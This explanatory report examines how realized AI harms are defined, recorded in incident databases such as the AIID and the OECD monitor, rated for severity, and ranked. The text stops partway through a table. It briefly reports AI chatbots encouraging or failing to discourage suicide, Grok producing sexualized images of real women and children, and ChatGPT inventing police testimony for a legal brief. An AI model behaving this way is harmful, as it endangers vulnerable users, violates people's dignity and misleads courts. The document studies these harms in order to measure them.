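# Ranking realized AI harms by prevalence, severity and who bears them

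## What counts as a realized AI harm and what it means to rank harms

A realized AI harm is damage to people, property, rights or the environment that has already happened and in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system played a part. Examples include voice-cloning fraud, sexual deepfakes, wrongful decisions about benefits and jobs, crashes of automated cars and bad advice from chatbots. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of such cases. In September 2026 its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed an Australian patient whose medical record reportedly contained a false claim of illegal drug use, added by an AI note-taking tool. It also listed a Florida man who had allegedly used AI "nudification" tools to make and spread sexual images of a former neighbor.

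Regulators, companies and researchers cannot address every AI harm at once, so they set priorities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends setting them by projected impact. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) treats projected impact as depending mainly on how often a risk causes harm in practice and on who is at risk. But even before any counting begins, the people who keep the records disagree about what belongs in them, and "the biggest harm" has several meanings that rank the same harms differently.

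### Harm, risk, hazard and incident

Following NIST, Li and colleagues define harm as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests". For them, risk combines how large a future harm would be with how likely it is. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats risk the same way and gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if many people live nearby. A realized harm has already happened, so its likelihood is no longer in question, but how bad it was and whether AI had anything to do with it may still be uncertain.

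Some harms are also easier to see than others. In *Adding structure to AI Harm*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which people cannot directly observe or which has no physical effect. CSET says data on tangible harm are more consistent and easier to analyze. A ranking based on the harms that are easiest to record will therefore tend to give more weight to injuries and financial losses than to harms such as privacy violations.

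Most records of AI harm consist of "incidents", a term that is defined in different ways. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) gave the AI Incident Database's short definition as "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." The current version, in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), adds that the harm may be to people, property or the environment. To decide whether a system is "implicated", editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI. The system need not be the only cause or the main one, and it need not have malfunctioned. A scam that uses a deepfake counts even if the software worked as its makers intended.

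The OECD definition is longer. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of at least one AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of certain kinds. Perset and Aranda list these as:

- injury or damage to health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights;
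- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard, in turn, is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" but has not done so.

The two definitions treat near harm differently. The AIID editors define near harm as a chain of events that an AI system helped set off, that could readily have ended in harm, and that something outside the system stopped. For example, if a fraudster clones a relative's voice and a bank employee steps in just before the victim transfers the money, Atherton and McGregor would record an incident, provided that someone has documented the chain of events. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards instead. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, side with the AIID, since they count events in which AI systems "cause or nearly cause harm" as incidents. Counting realized harms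 therefore requires removing near harms from the incident count, and the number to remove depends on which definition the count used.

The OECD definition also covers a "series of events", so small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. The AIID requires a specific event or a bounded episode, and its editors file a study that reports only a general pattern as an "issue", their term for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. McGregor and colleagues called their own definition "eventy". It works well for a car crash but poorly for diffuse harm, which builds up across many people or occasions without any single event that a person could report. Li and colleagues, who analyzed 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, left out the OECD's collection, partly because its definition was broader and partly because software rather than people curates it. They accepted that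 their data would therefore be unlikely to capture harms such as a gradual loss of human creativity and critical thinking.

### When nobody knows whether AI was involved

On December 4, 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defense brief cited two cases that do not exist. The lawyer admitted this and acknowledged that she had not checked enough. She could not explain how the citations had got there, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court struck the citations and the arguments attached to them, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel and did not determine where the citations had come from. Axis Intelligence still listed the case among the 48 incidents in its tracker of language model failures. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) pointed out that the tracker's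 published rules exclude judgments that leave the origin of a false citation open.

The harm in *State v. Smith* is reasonably clear, since a defendant lost part of the argument in an appeal, but the role of AI is unclear. Under the OECD's wording an AI system has to lead to the harm, so the case is an incident only if the lawyer's denial is wrong, and nobody has shown whether it is. Under the AIID's short definition an allegation is enough, but somebody has to make it. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check that a source describes the material as AI-generated and does not merely suspect it. An editor who followed that rule would probably leave the case out.

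An earlier Nebraska case is harder to classify. In *Prososki v. Regan*, decided in March 2026, the same court dismissed an appeal after finding fictitious cases and invented quotations in the brief. The lawyer denied using AI and blamed a cracked laptop screen and careless copying from a legal database. The brief had 57 errors in 63 citations, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026). This time the court itself called the brief "potentially AI-generated", as quoted in Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026). That gives some basis for the word "alleged", and an AIID editor might enter the case with "reportedly" in the title. Another might decide that "potentially" expresses only a suspicion. The OECD definition doesn't settle the question, but in practice a news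 story's wording may, because language models sort press articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

In *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, Scarcella (2026) reported for Reuters that a defense lawyer in New Mexico had filed a brief with made-up police testimony and witnesses who never existed. The lawyer said he had prepared it with help from ChatGPT, and the state's highest court held him in contempt. This case is an incident under any of these definitions. But people who agree on what the lawyers filed in all three cases could defensibly count one, two or three of the briefs as AI harms, depending on the definition they use.

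### What a ranking measures

Even with an agreed list of cases, "how big is this harm?" can refer to several quantities.

*Prevalence* is how common a harm is in a stated population over a stated period, for example the share of adults in one country who lost money to a cloned voice last year. The word is often used more loosely. Li and colleagues, for example, report the prevalence of different harms as shares of their 499 incidents, which they caution are probably not representative of what happens in the world.

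*Breadth* is the number of people a harm reaches. It means little unless there is a harm. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that thousands of complaints about a chatbot outage do not make it an incident unless the outage had a serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care. *Severity* is how bad the harm is for each person or in each incident.

*Burden* is the total harm, weighted by severity. If there are *n*₁ cases with severity weight *s*₁, *n*₂ cases with weight *s*₂ and so on, the burden is *n*₁*s*₁ + *n*₂*s*₂ + … Someone has to choose the weights, which determine how many small losses equal one large one.

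*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes *exposure* as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Typical measures are miles driven and conversations held. Harm per exposure can fall while the burden rises. For example, if automated cars have twice as many crashes as last year but drive four times as far, crashes per mile have halved.

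To rank harms by any of these quantities, an analyst must first choose a unit, a population and a period. The unit may be a database entry, an event, a victim, a dollar or a lost year of life, and these are not interchangeable. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, which contained two harms, and 12 for 2025, which contained an estimated 10,014 to 110,025. Two of the 12 entries accounted for almost the whole increase in harms, because each summarized a pattern across many users or chatbots. The number of entries grew sixfold and the estimated number of harms grew at least five-thousandfold, but neither figure is a good estimate of the real trend.

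To prevent such confusion, Mengesha and colleagues propose a fixed form of question, which asks how many events of a stated kind occur in a stated period among a stated group with a stated opportunity to come to harm. Analysts must still decide which group and event to use, but they have to state their choice.

### Three invented cases in three orders

How harms rank depends on the unit used to count them, as an invented example shows. Suppose three AI systems go wrong in the same country in the same year. In case A, a billing system wrongly charges a million people $50 each. In case B, a welfare eligibility system wrongly cuts off 2,000 poor people, who each lose $10,000 in benefits. In case C, ten people die after a system gives them wrong medical advice. Journalists write about all three, and an incident database records one entry for A, eight for B and five for C.

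| Case | People harmed | Loss to each person | Database entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrongful charges | 1,000,000 | $50 | 1 |
| B: lost benefits | 2,000 | $10,000 | 8 |
| C: deaths | 10 | Life | 5 |

Ranking by number of entries gives the order B, C, A. This order depends on how many separate stories reporters found and how editors divided those stories into entries. It doesn't account for how many people each entry covers or how badly those people were harmed, so a million overcharged customers count an eighth as much as 2,000 benefit claimants.

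Ranking by people harmed gives A, B, C. This ranking treats a death the same as a $50 charge, so it ignores both severity and the poverty of the people in case B. Ranking by dollars lost fixes only part of this. Victims lost $50 million in total in case A and $20 million in case B, so A still ranks first, even though each person in B lost 200 times as much and was poorer to begin with. Case C can't be ranked in dollars unless someone assigns a dollar value to a life.

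Ranking by severity per person reverses the order to C, B, A. The number of victims doesn't affect this ranking. Case C would still be first if one person had died instead of ten, and case A would still be last if the company had overcharged a hundred million people. A ranking by burden would reflect both the number of victims and the severity, but its order depends on the weights, and choosing them is partly a moral question.

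The population and the period can also change how the cases compare. If the billing company has 50 million customers, the welfare office 40,000 claimants and the medical system 10,000 users, the harm reached 2% of the people in case A, 5% in B and 0.1% in C, so the order by prevalence is B, A, C. If the wrongful charges built up over ten years, they would have harmed 100,000 people a year instead of a million, which is 50 times as many as in case B rather than 500.

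Nobody has a table this complete for real harms, and the evidence that might fill one in is scattered across many kinds of sources. Incident databases list and describe cases, which makes them good for showing that a kind of harm exists. Complaint files, official inquiries and mandatory reports cover narrower fields but often have better counts. Surveys can reach victims who never complained to anyone. Mileage and usage figures are needed to calculate rates of harm per mile or per use. Audits and experiments can detect harms that the victims themselves cannot see, such as a hiring tool that scores one group of applicants lower than another. Where there are no usable measurements, researchers ask panels of experts for their judgment.

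## Incident databases and what their counts show

The best-known counts of AI incidents come from three public collections: the AIID, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC repository. All three rely mainly on news stories. People choose and group the stories in the AIID, while the OECD uses software for both tasks, and the two methods produce very different totals.

### How a news story becomes an entry

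The AIID depends on volunteers, who send in news articles and, less often, court filings, academic articles and social media posts. Mengesha and colleagues learned from the AIID that it had received 5,866 submissions by the first half of 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, but a few run keyword alerts or search in other languages.

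An editor first files the article as a "report" and then decides which "incident", if any, it documents. Atherton and McGregor have editors check the event, the AI system, its role, the harm and the evidence. One source that supports the essential facts is enough evidence. If the database already has an entry on the same event, the editor adds the article to it, along with any later lawsuits, recalls and investigations. If not, the editor opens a new entry with a number, a cautious title, a description of about 500 characters and tags for the developer, the deployer, the system and the people harmed.

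Each entry also needs a date, and editors prefer the date of the event to the date of the report. Totals for past years therefore keep growing as editors add older cases. In September 2026, according to its front page, the AI Incident Database added a 2022 news story about a Kansas police lieutenant who had used license-plate readers to monitor his estranged wife. That same week it added a story about an October 2024 knife attack on three small boys in Zurich, which the attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan.

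The OECD monitor has no volunteers and no editor for each entry. The OECD describes an automated process with five steps:

1. Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events that carry tags such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".
2. A small language model reads the summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
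3. The models then sort the individual articles, and the majority decides. If an event starts as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes a title and summary from three articles by highly ranked outlets, and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model judges whether the new event belongs with any of them. If none fits, the event becomes a new entry.

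The process runs daily on events that are one to four days old and adds articles to an entry for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that a later article about the same case is likely to become a separate event. The current method dates from November 2024. Older entries came from a different machine-learning method, and the OECD has been relabeling them, so a jump or drop in the count around that date may be unrelated to AI harm.

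AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies") covers simpler algorithms and automation as well as AI. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, say it focuses on cases where such systems cause harm or people misuse them, with particular attention to transparency and accountability. Each entry has a short narrative, links to the sources and notes on who built and deployed the system. For their study, they took 1,478 entries from AIAAIC, 1,200 from the AIID and 7,027 from the OECD. They did not remove duplicates across the three collections, so the combined 9,705 entries probably describe considerably fewer incidents.

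### Why the OECD's total is six times the AIID's

In the first half of 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AIID. The OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 hazards. An AIID export from June 10, 2026 contained 1,498 incidents, and by September 19 the newest entry was number 1,697. Editors retire a number when they merge two entries, so that last figure isn't a total.

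Some of the gap reflects wider coverage, because software can scan the world's news every day, whereas an event reaches the AIID only if a volunteer notices it and an editor has time for it. The two definitions also treat near harm differently, but that doesn't explain the gap, since this difference alone should make the AIID's list longer.

Much of the rest is probably repetition and loose sorting. Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD monitor for chatbot cases involving suicide and self-harm, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite stories (articles describing a pattern across many cases instead of one event), three cases remained, with four people harmed. For 2024, eight entries were reduced to one case.

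Of the AIID's 12 matching entries for 2025, six concerned individual people, three were composites, and three reported safety tests in which testers had drawn harmful answers out of chatbots. On this topic, the OECD monitor therefore had about six times as many entries as the AIID, roughly the same ratio as for the full collections, but half as many individual cases. The comparison is rough because the two searches used different filters. The topic may also be an extreme case, because a suicide followed by a lawsuit attracts news coverage for months, and the four-day limit then splits one death into several entries. Still, having six times as many entries does not mean that the larger collection has recorded six times as much harm.

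### What has grown since 2021

The AIID has roughly doubled in less than two years. It held just over 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, for TIME, that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the total for all of 2024.

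Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that part of this growth comes from closer media attention. The OECD has tried to allow for that by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related news events. In a conference talk about the monitor, the OECD team reported that incidents had risen in absolute terms but stayed stable as a share of AI news. On the monitor's website, the OECD says the share has fallen. Either way, recorded incidents have grown no faster than AI news. This is a reason to distrust the raw trend, but it doesn't rule out an increase in harm, since more stories about investment and new products would also lower the share.

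The June 2026 export can be broken down by type of incident. It comes from the AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT that uses a language model to classify every incident in the AIID. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give the number in each domain:

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
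| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

Some domains in this table, such as "malicious actors", describe who caused the harm, while others, such as "discrimination", describe what the harm was, so the table is not a ranking of harms. A fake sexual image of a classmate could go under malicious actors, toxicity or privacy, but each incident gets only one domain. The first row is large partly because it covers many different kinds of deliberate harm, from investment scams to political disinformation.

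Deliberate misuse has nevertheless grown most. Reports of malicious actors using AI rose eightfold from 2022, according to Booth, mostly because of scams and disinformation. In the MIT data, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose clearly between 2021 and 2025, and the share caused intentionally rose every year. Before 2023, the systems reported most often included automated vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving the other three combined, and systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents.

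Incidents in the human-computer interaction domain, which includes delusions linked to chatbots, also rose in 2025, though from a very low base. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell that year. The share of incidents that MIT attributes to a system's lack of capability or robustness has been falling since 2021, but such failures may not have become rarer. If a category goes from 40 of 100 incidents to 60 of 300, its count rises by half even though its share halves. The same caution applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts coverage into 14 themes and describes each theme's share as increasing, intermittent or declining.

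These trends also depend on how accurately MIT's language model classifies incidents. MIT says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative. That level of agreement is probably good enough to support an eightfold rise, but it is less reliable for small changes in a domain with 42 incidents.

### Why an entry is a poor unit

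A deeper problem is that entries do not represent equal amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate the lowest and highest number of victims for each AIID entry. For deepfake investment scams, they found 13 entries in 2024, with an estimated 13 to 1,101 victims, and 21 entries in 2025, with an estimated 23 to 970,166. The number of entries rose by about 60%, but the number of victims might have fallen, or might have risen by a factor of tens of thousands. Part of this uncertainty probably comes from the brevity of the entries. By default, the model received only the title, the short description and the parties involved, and a 500-character summary of a scam often gives no victim count.

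The number of entries can also stay the same while the number of people harmed changes. The same method found six entries on wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors in 2022 and six in 2024. The 2022 entries covered six people, and the 2024 entries covered between 15 and 71.

Better editing would not fully solve this, because many harms have no obvious unit to count. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care. An editor could record one incident or one for each family. It is also unclear when the incident ended, or when it began, because nobody knows exactly when the faulty algorithm entered the process. If the database requires one row and one date, the editor has to decide both without a clear basis.

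Repeated harms also complicate the counts. One car model can brake without reason on many highways, and one chatbot can give thousands of people the same false answer. Editors can file a repeat as a "variant" of a known incident if the system, cause and harm are all similar, or give it its own entry if merging would hide something important, such as a different place or institution. Investigators and reporters often make that choice for them by describing a group of crashes together, without the details needed to tell them apart.

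One event can count twice. Paeth and colleagues point to entries for entire Russian disinformation campaigns and a separate entry for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Under the current guide, a campaign and one of its parts can have separate entries if the part has, for example, its own victim or date, but editors should not open an entry for every post or target. Both rules make sense for an archive meant to help people find cases, but they make the total hard to interpret.

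Booth's account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows that the number of database entries can differ greatly from the number of harms. After an update in late December 2025, users had Grok sexualize photographs of real women and children, and by one estimate it produced 6,700 sexualized images an hour. An editor could reasonably count the whole episode as one incident, the same count as if a teenager made one such image of a classmate and the local paper reported it.

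Diffuse harm fits this format worst. A recommendation algorithm may amplify misinformation or reinforce inequality across a whole society without visibly injuring any one user. Paeth and colleagues consider such cases among the most pressing to identify and the hardest to compare with others. The AIID accepts some of them, so a harm to society and a dented car can each appear as one row.

### What the collections are good for

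The collections are much better evidence that a kind of harm happens than of how often it happens. One well-documented case is enough to show that it happens, provided the reader checks the documents behind it. AIID editors record allegations without ruling on them. One entry from September 2026 concerns a former police officer in California who tracked a woman and her romantic partners. It is based on a prosecutor's press release announcing his guilty plea, which is strong evidence that he misused confidential police databases. But his use of a particular license-plate reader system, which makes the case an AI incident, is still marked "reportedly" in the entry's title.

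Mengesha and colleagues also use counts as a lower bound, because the true amount of harm cannot be less than the amount on record. This holds only if someone has removed the duplicates, near harms and safety tests, and if the allegations are true. Even then, the lower bound can be unreliable. Their method gave at least 15 wrongful arrests from facial recognition in 2024, but the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had documented only two for that year. Either the ACLU's list was far from complete or the language model counted people whom the police had not wrongly arrested. Mengesha and colleagues concede that the lower bound is usually too low to have much effect on their final estimates.

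The reports attached to an entry often describe how the harm came about, which a count cannot show. They can include what a scammer said, which safeguard failed and who might have stopped it, and an analyst needs such details to decide what better data should count. But Booth found that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. When a deepfake scam spreads on Facebook, reporters name Meta, but they often cannot tell which tool the scammers used to make the video. Counting entries by company would therefore favor companies whose tools are hard to identify. Atherton and McGregor also warn that a high count may only mean that a company sells many products.

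## Scoring the severity of recorded incidents

Because one database entry can represent far more harm than another, researchers have tried to rate the severity of each incident. Much of that work builds on CSET's list of harm types, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies such ratings to the whole AIID. Two related papers propose ways to turn ratings into a ranking of harm types. One of their measures ranks environmental damage first, although hardly any recorded incidents involve it.

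### CSET's list of harm types

CSET published its framework in July 2023, after its staff had spent a year annotating about 100 AIID incidents. CSET counts something as an AI harm if an entity experienced harm, or potential harm, directly linked to the behavior of an AI system. It therefore excludes a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had not set the brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI did not contribute to the crash.

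The framework lists ten suggested types of harm. Five are tangible: physical harm, lost money, and damage to infrastructure, property or the natural environment. The other five are intangible: detrimental content, differential treatment, and harm to human or civil rights, democratic norms or privacy. CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, an AI-powered camera at a Scottish soccer match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would say it caused the fans or the referee emotional distress.

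CSET left severity for later work, partly because intangible harm is hard to measure. Its earlier taxonomy, from 2021, included one overall severity rating for each incident. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, annotators rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and could not rate 16. These figures are hard to use for realized harm because the definitions also cover harm that nearly happened. Some ratings also don't fit the definitions. Eight of the 100 incidents involved a death, which should make an incident at least "severe", but at most seven can have been rated severe or higher.

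### How the MIT tracker rates an incident

The MIT tracker rates each type of harm separately. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sends each incident to a language model twice. The first time, the model reads the news reports, writes a summary and lists the harms. The second time, it rates the severity of those harms from the list alone, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to mistakes. The tool also saves a short justification for each decision so people can trace errors.

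A June 2025 update to the AI Incident Tracker (2025) changed the rating scale from 0–10 to 1–5 and revised the definitions to make them less ambiguous. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten come from CSET. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

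MIT FutureTech has published the thresholds for a version of this scale that researchers adapted for a panel of AI experts. Three of the ten harm types in that version are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
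| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on over 1 million people, up to a societal collapse of privacy |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

A $50 billion loss fits none of these levels. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that they first set the threshold for catastrophic loss at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion, partly because estimates already put some current damage above $10 billion, and accepted the resulting gap between levels.

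The levels are also very wide. One death and 99 deaths both count as level 3. The tracker assigns a physical harm rating of level 4 to a 2018 aviation entry, evidently the Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people. On the expert panel's version of the scale, a disaster that killed 900,000 people would get the same rating.

### Where the ratings fall and how far people agree with them

Giudici and colleagues analyzed the June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents, which still used the ten original harm types. Each type has three ratings: one for direct harm, one for indirect harm, and one for harm that the model inferred. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) had a rating of 1 and ten had a rating of 5. If the tracker's top rating means a loss of $10 billion or more, ten AI incidents would each have directly caused a loss that large. An analyst should check those ten by hand before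 relying on them.

Other types of harm are rarer still. An earlier page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, reported that only one incident was rated above negligible for direct environmental damage. The share of negligible ratings is high partly because an incident with no reported harm of a given type is rated negligible for that type. A scam that emptied someone's bank account, for instance, normally adds negligible ratings for both physical and environmental harm.

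Incidents with moderate or high ratings for several types of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* page. Much of that increase reflects the growth of the AIID database, which Booth reported was about 50% a year at the time.

The reliability of the ratings is uncertain. In early spot checks, Mylius found that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents, and by much more in a few. Those checks used an older, longer scale, on which a two-point error matters less than on the current one. Differences were more common for qualitative harms than for those with numerical thresholds.

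The best available test is a pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on each of the ten original types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. They then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus ratings, and MIT compared eight language models' ratings with that consensus.

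MIT measured agreement with a quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The formula squares the distance between two ratings, so a 1 against a 3 counts four times as much as a 1 against a 2. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The two reviewers' agreement with each other scored 0.31, which is conventionally considered only "fair", so their disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. Several of the models agreed with the consensus at least that well.

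MIT is therefore using a low standard when it says that its classifier performs about as well as a human expert. The comparison also somewhat favors the models, since a consensus reached after discussion is probably less erratic than one person's ratings. However, kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if most ratings fall in the same level, as they do here. Ten incidents are too few to settle the matter, and the pilot did not cover the three newer types of harm. For now, a single rating is weak evidence of an incident's severity. A large difference between two groups of incidents is more reliable, provided that the model does not make the same mistake throughout one group.

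A scale can also miss severe harm when the raters apply it correctly. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar five-level scale on ten incidents. Two of them, a large number of nonconsensual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, reached level 3 for several types of harm and level 4 for none, although regulators had treated the harm as severe. The level descriptions did not cover distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, and the scale had no rule for combining several 3s. MIT's new category for psychological harm addresses that gap in the descriptions but doesn't supply a rule for combining ratings.

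### Why the levels cannot simply be averaged

The five levels form an ordinal scale, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Averaging them assumes that each step is the same size. Suppose one kind of fraud has two incidents, each with a loss of $5 million (level 3), so its average is 3. Another kind has one loss of $5,000 (level 1) and one of $500 million (level 4), so its average is only 2.5, even though it cost victims 50 times as much.

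The order of the averages also depends on the numbers chosen as labels. If the levels were labeled 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100, their order would stay the same, but the two averages would be 3 and 5.5.

Comparing levels across types of harm is harder still. On the panel's scale, level 3 starts at one death or a loss of $1 million, level 4 at about 100 deaths or $100 million, and level 5 at a million deaths or $100 billion. If equal levels meant equally bad harm, a death would be worth $1 million at the start of levels 3 and 4 but only $100,000 at the start of level 5. Nobody chose these values deliberately. Mylius says the tracker does not treat the same level as equivalent across types of harm. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about their own scale, which puts permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths, though its severity might be closer to that of 100 million deaths.

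Even if the steps between severity levels are unequal, an analyst can count how many incidents of one type of harm reach a given level, or find the median level. For example, an analyst can report how many incidents caused at least one death. But someone has to choose moral weights to judge whether those incidents outweigh a given number of privacy breaches.

### AI Harmonics: ranking by position on the scale

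Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, propose a measure called AIH to rank types of harm without exact severity figures. It works in four steps:

1. Put the *M* severity levels in order, from least to most severe.
2. For one type of harm, find the share of cases at each level. Call these shares *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on.
3. Draw a graph with the running total of the shares on the horizontal axis and the level divided by *M* on the vertical axis. Start at zero and join the points with straight lines.
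4. AIH is the area under the line. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a higher priority.

The area has a simple form. The cases at level *k* form a strip of width *f*ₖ and average height (*k* − ½)/*M*. Adding the strips together gives:

AIH = (average level − ½) ÷ *M*

So AIH is the average level on a different scale. Vei and colleagues present it as depending only on the order of the levels, but moving a case from level 1 to level 2 raises AIH exactly as much as moving one from level 4 to level 5, so the problem with averages remains. They also find that AIH agrees closely with the Criticality Index, a measure from research on cyber risk. This agreement is inevitable, because they show that each measure can be calculated from the other with a linear formula.

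To try out the measure, Vei and colleagues used 816 expert annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC repository. The annotations recorded who suffered which type of harm but not how severe it was, so the researchers ranked nine groups of people and organizations and used the ranks as severity levels. From lowest to highest, the groups were artists and content creators, "subjects", businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public. The researchers call this order illustrative and say that anyone using the method can change it.

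Political and economic harm had the highest AIH, at 0.85. Physical harm and psychological harm followed at 0.73 each, then emotional and psychological harm (a separate category in this data) and societal and cultural harm at 0.70 each. Human rights harm and reputational harm both scored 0.67. Autonomy (0.53) and financial and business harm (0.51) scored lowest. The paper concludes that political and physical harm need urgent attention.

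The calculation does not include how badly anyone was hurt, so it does not support that conclusion. Political harm scores high because it mostly affects the public and government, the groups at the top of the list. Under this order, a fatal injury to an artist would count for less than a trivial injury to a member of the public.

The researchers tested how much the order of the groups matters. When they randomly swapped neighboring groups up to five times, the ranking of harms barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. These swaps change the order only slightly, so the result shows that the ranking is robust to small disagreements about whose harm matters most. It is not robust to large ones, because when the researchers allowed any order, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. In a separate test, the top and bottom harms stayed in place after the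 researchers deleted 80% of the annotations at random.

### Lorenz zonoids: ranking by concentration

Giudici and colleagues also applied AIH to the MIT tracker, where the levels do describe how severe the harm was. They then proposed a different approach based on the Lorenz curve, a tool from the study of income inequality. The curve shows what share of all income the poorest 10%, 20% and so on receive. The Gini index summarizes it as a single number, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person in a large population has all of it. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once, in this case the direct, indirect and inferred ratings.

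For each type of harm, the method works as follows:

1. Count the incidents at each of the five severity levels, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. This gives a table with five rows and three columns.
2. Take every possible group of rows. For each group, calculate its share of the five rows and its share of the total in each column.
3. Plot these shares as points. The smallest convex shape that contains them all is the zonoid.
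4. Measure how unequal the rows are. One index, the relative distance-Gini, takes every pair of rows, divides the differences in each column by that column's average, and combines them into a distance. It then adds up all the distances and rescales the sum.

With *n* = 5 rows, *d* = 3 columns, *a*ᵢₛ as the count in row *i* and column *s*, and *ā*ₛ as the average of column *s*, the formula for the index is:

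R = (1 ÷ 2*dn*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ √[ Σₛ ((*a*ᵢₛ − *a*ⱼₛ) ÷ *ā*ₛ)² ]

A second index, the volume-Gini, uses the volume of an expanded version of the zonoid instead of distances. The two indices give the same ranking, except that financial harm and differential treatment swap places. The volume-Gini values appear below beside the AIH values for direct harm.

| Type of harm | AIH, direct harm | Volume-Gini, normalized |
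|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.499 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.525 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.537 |
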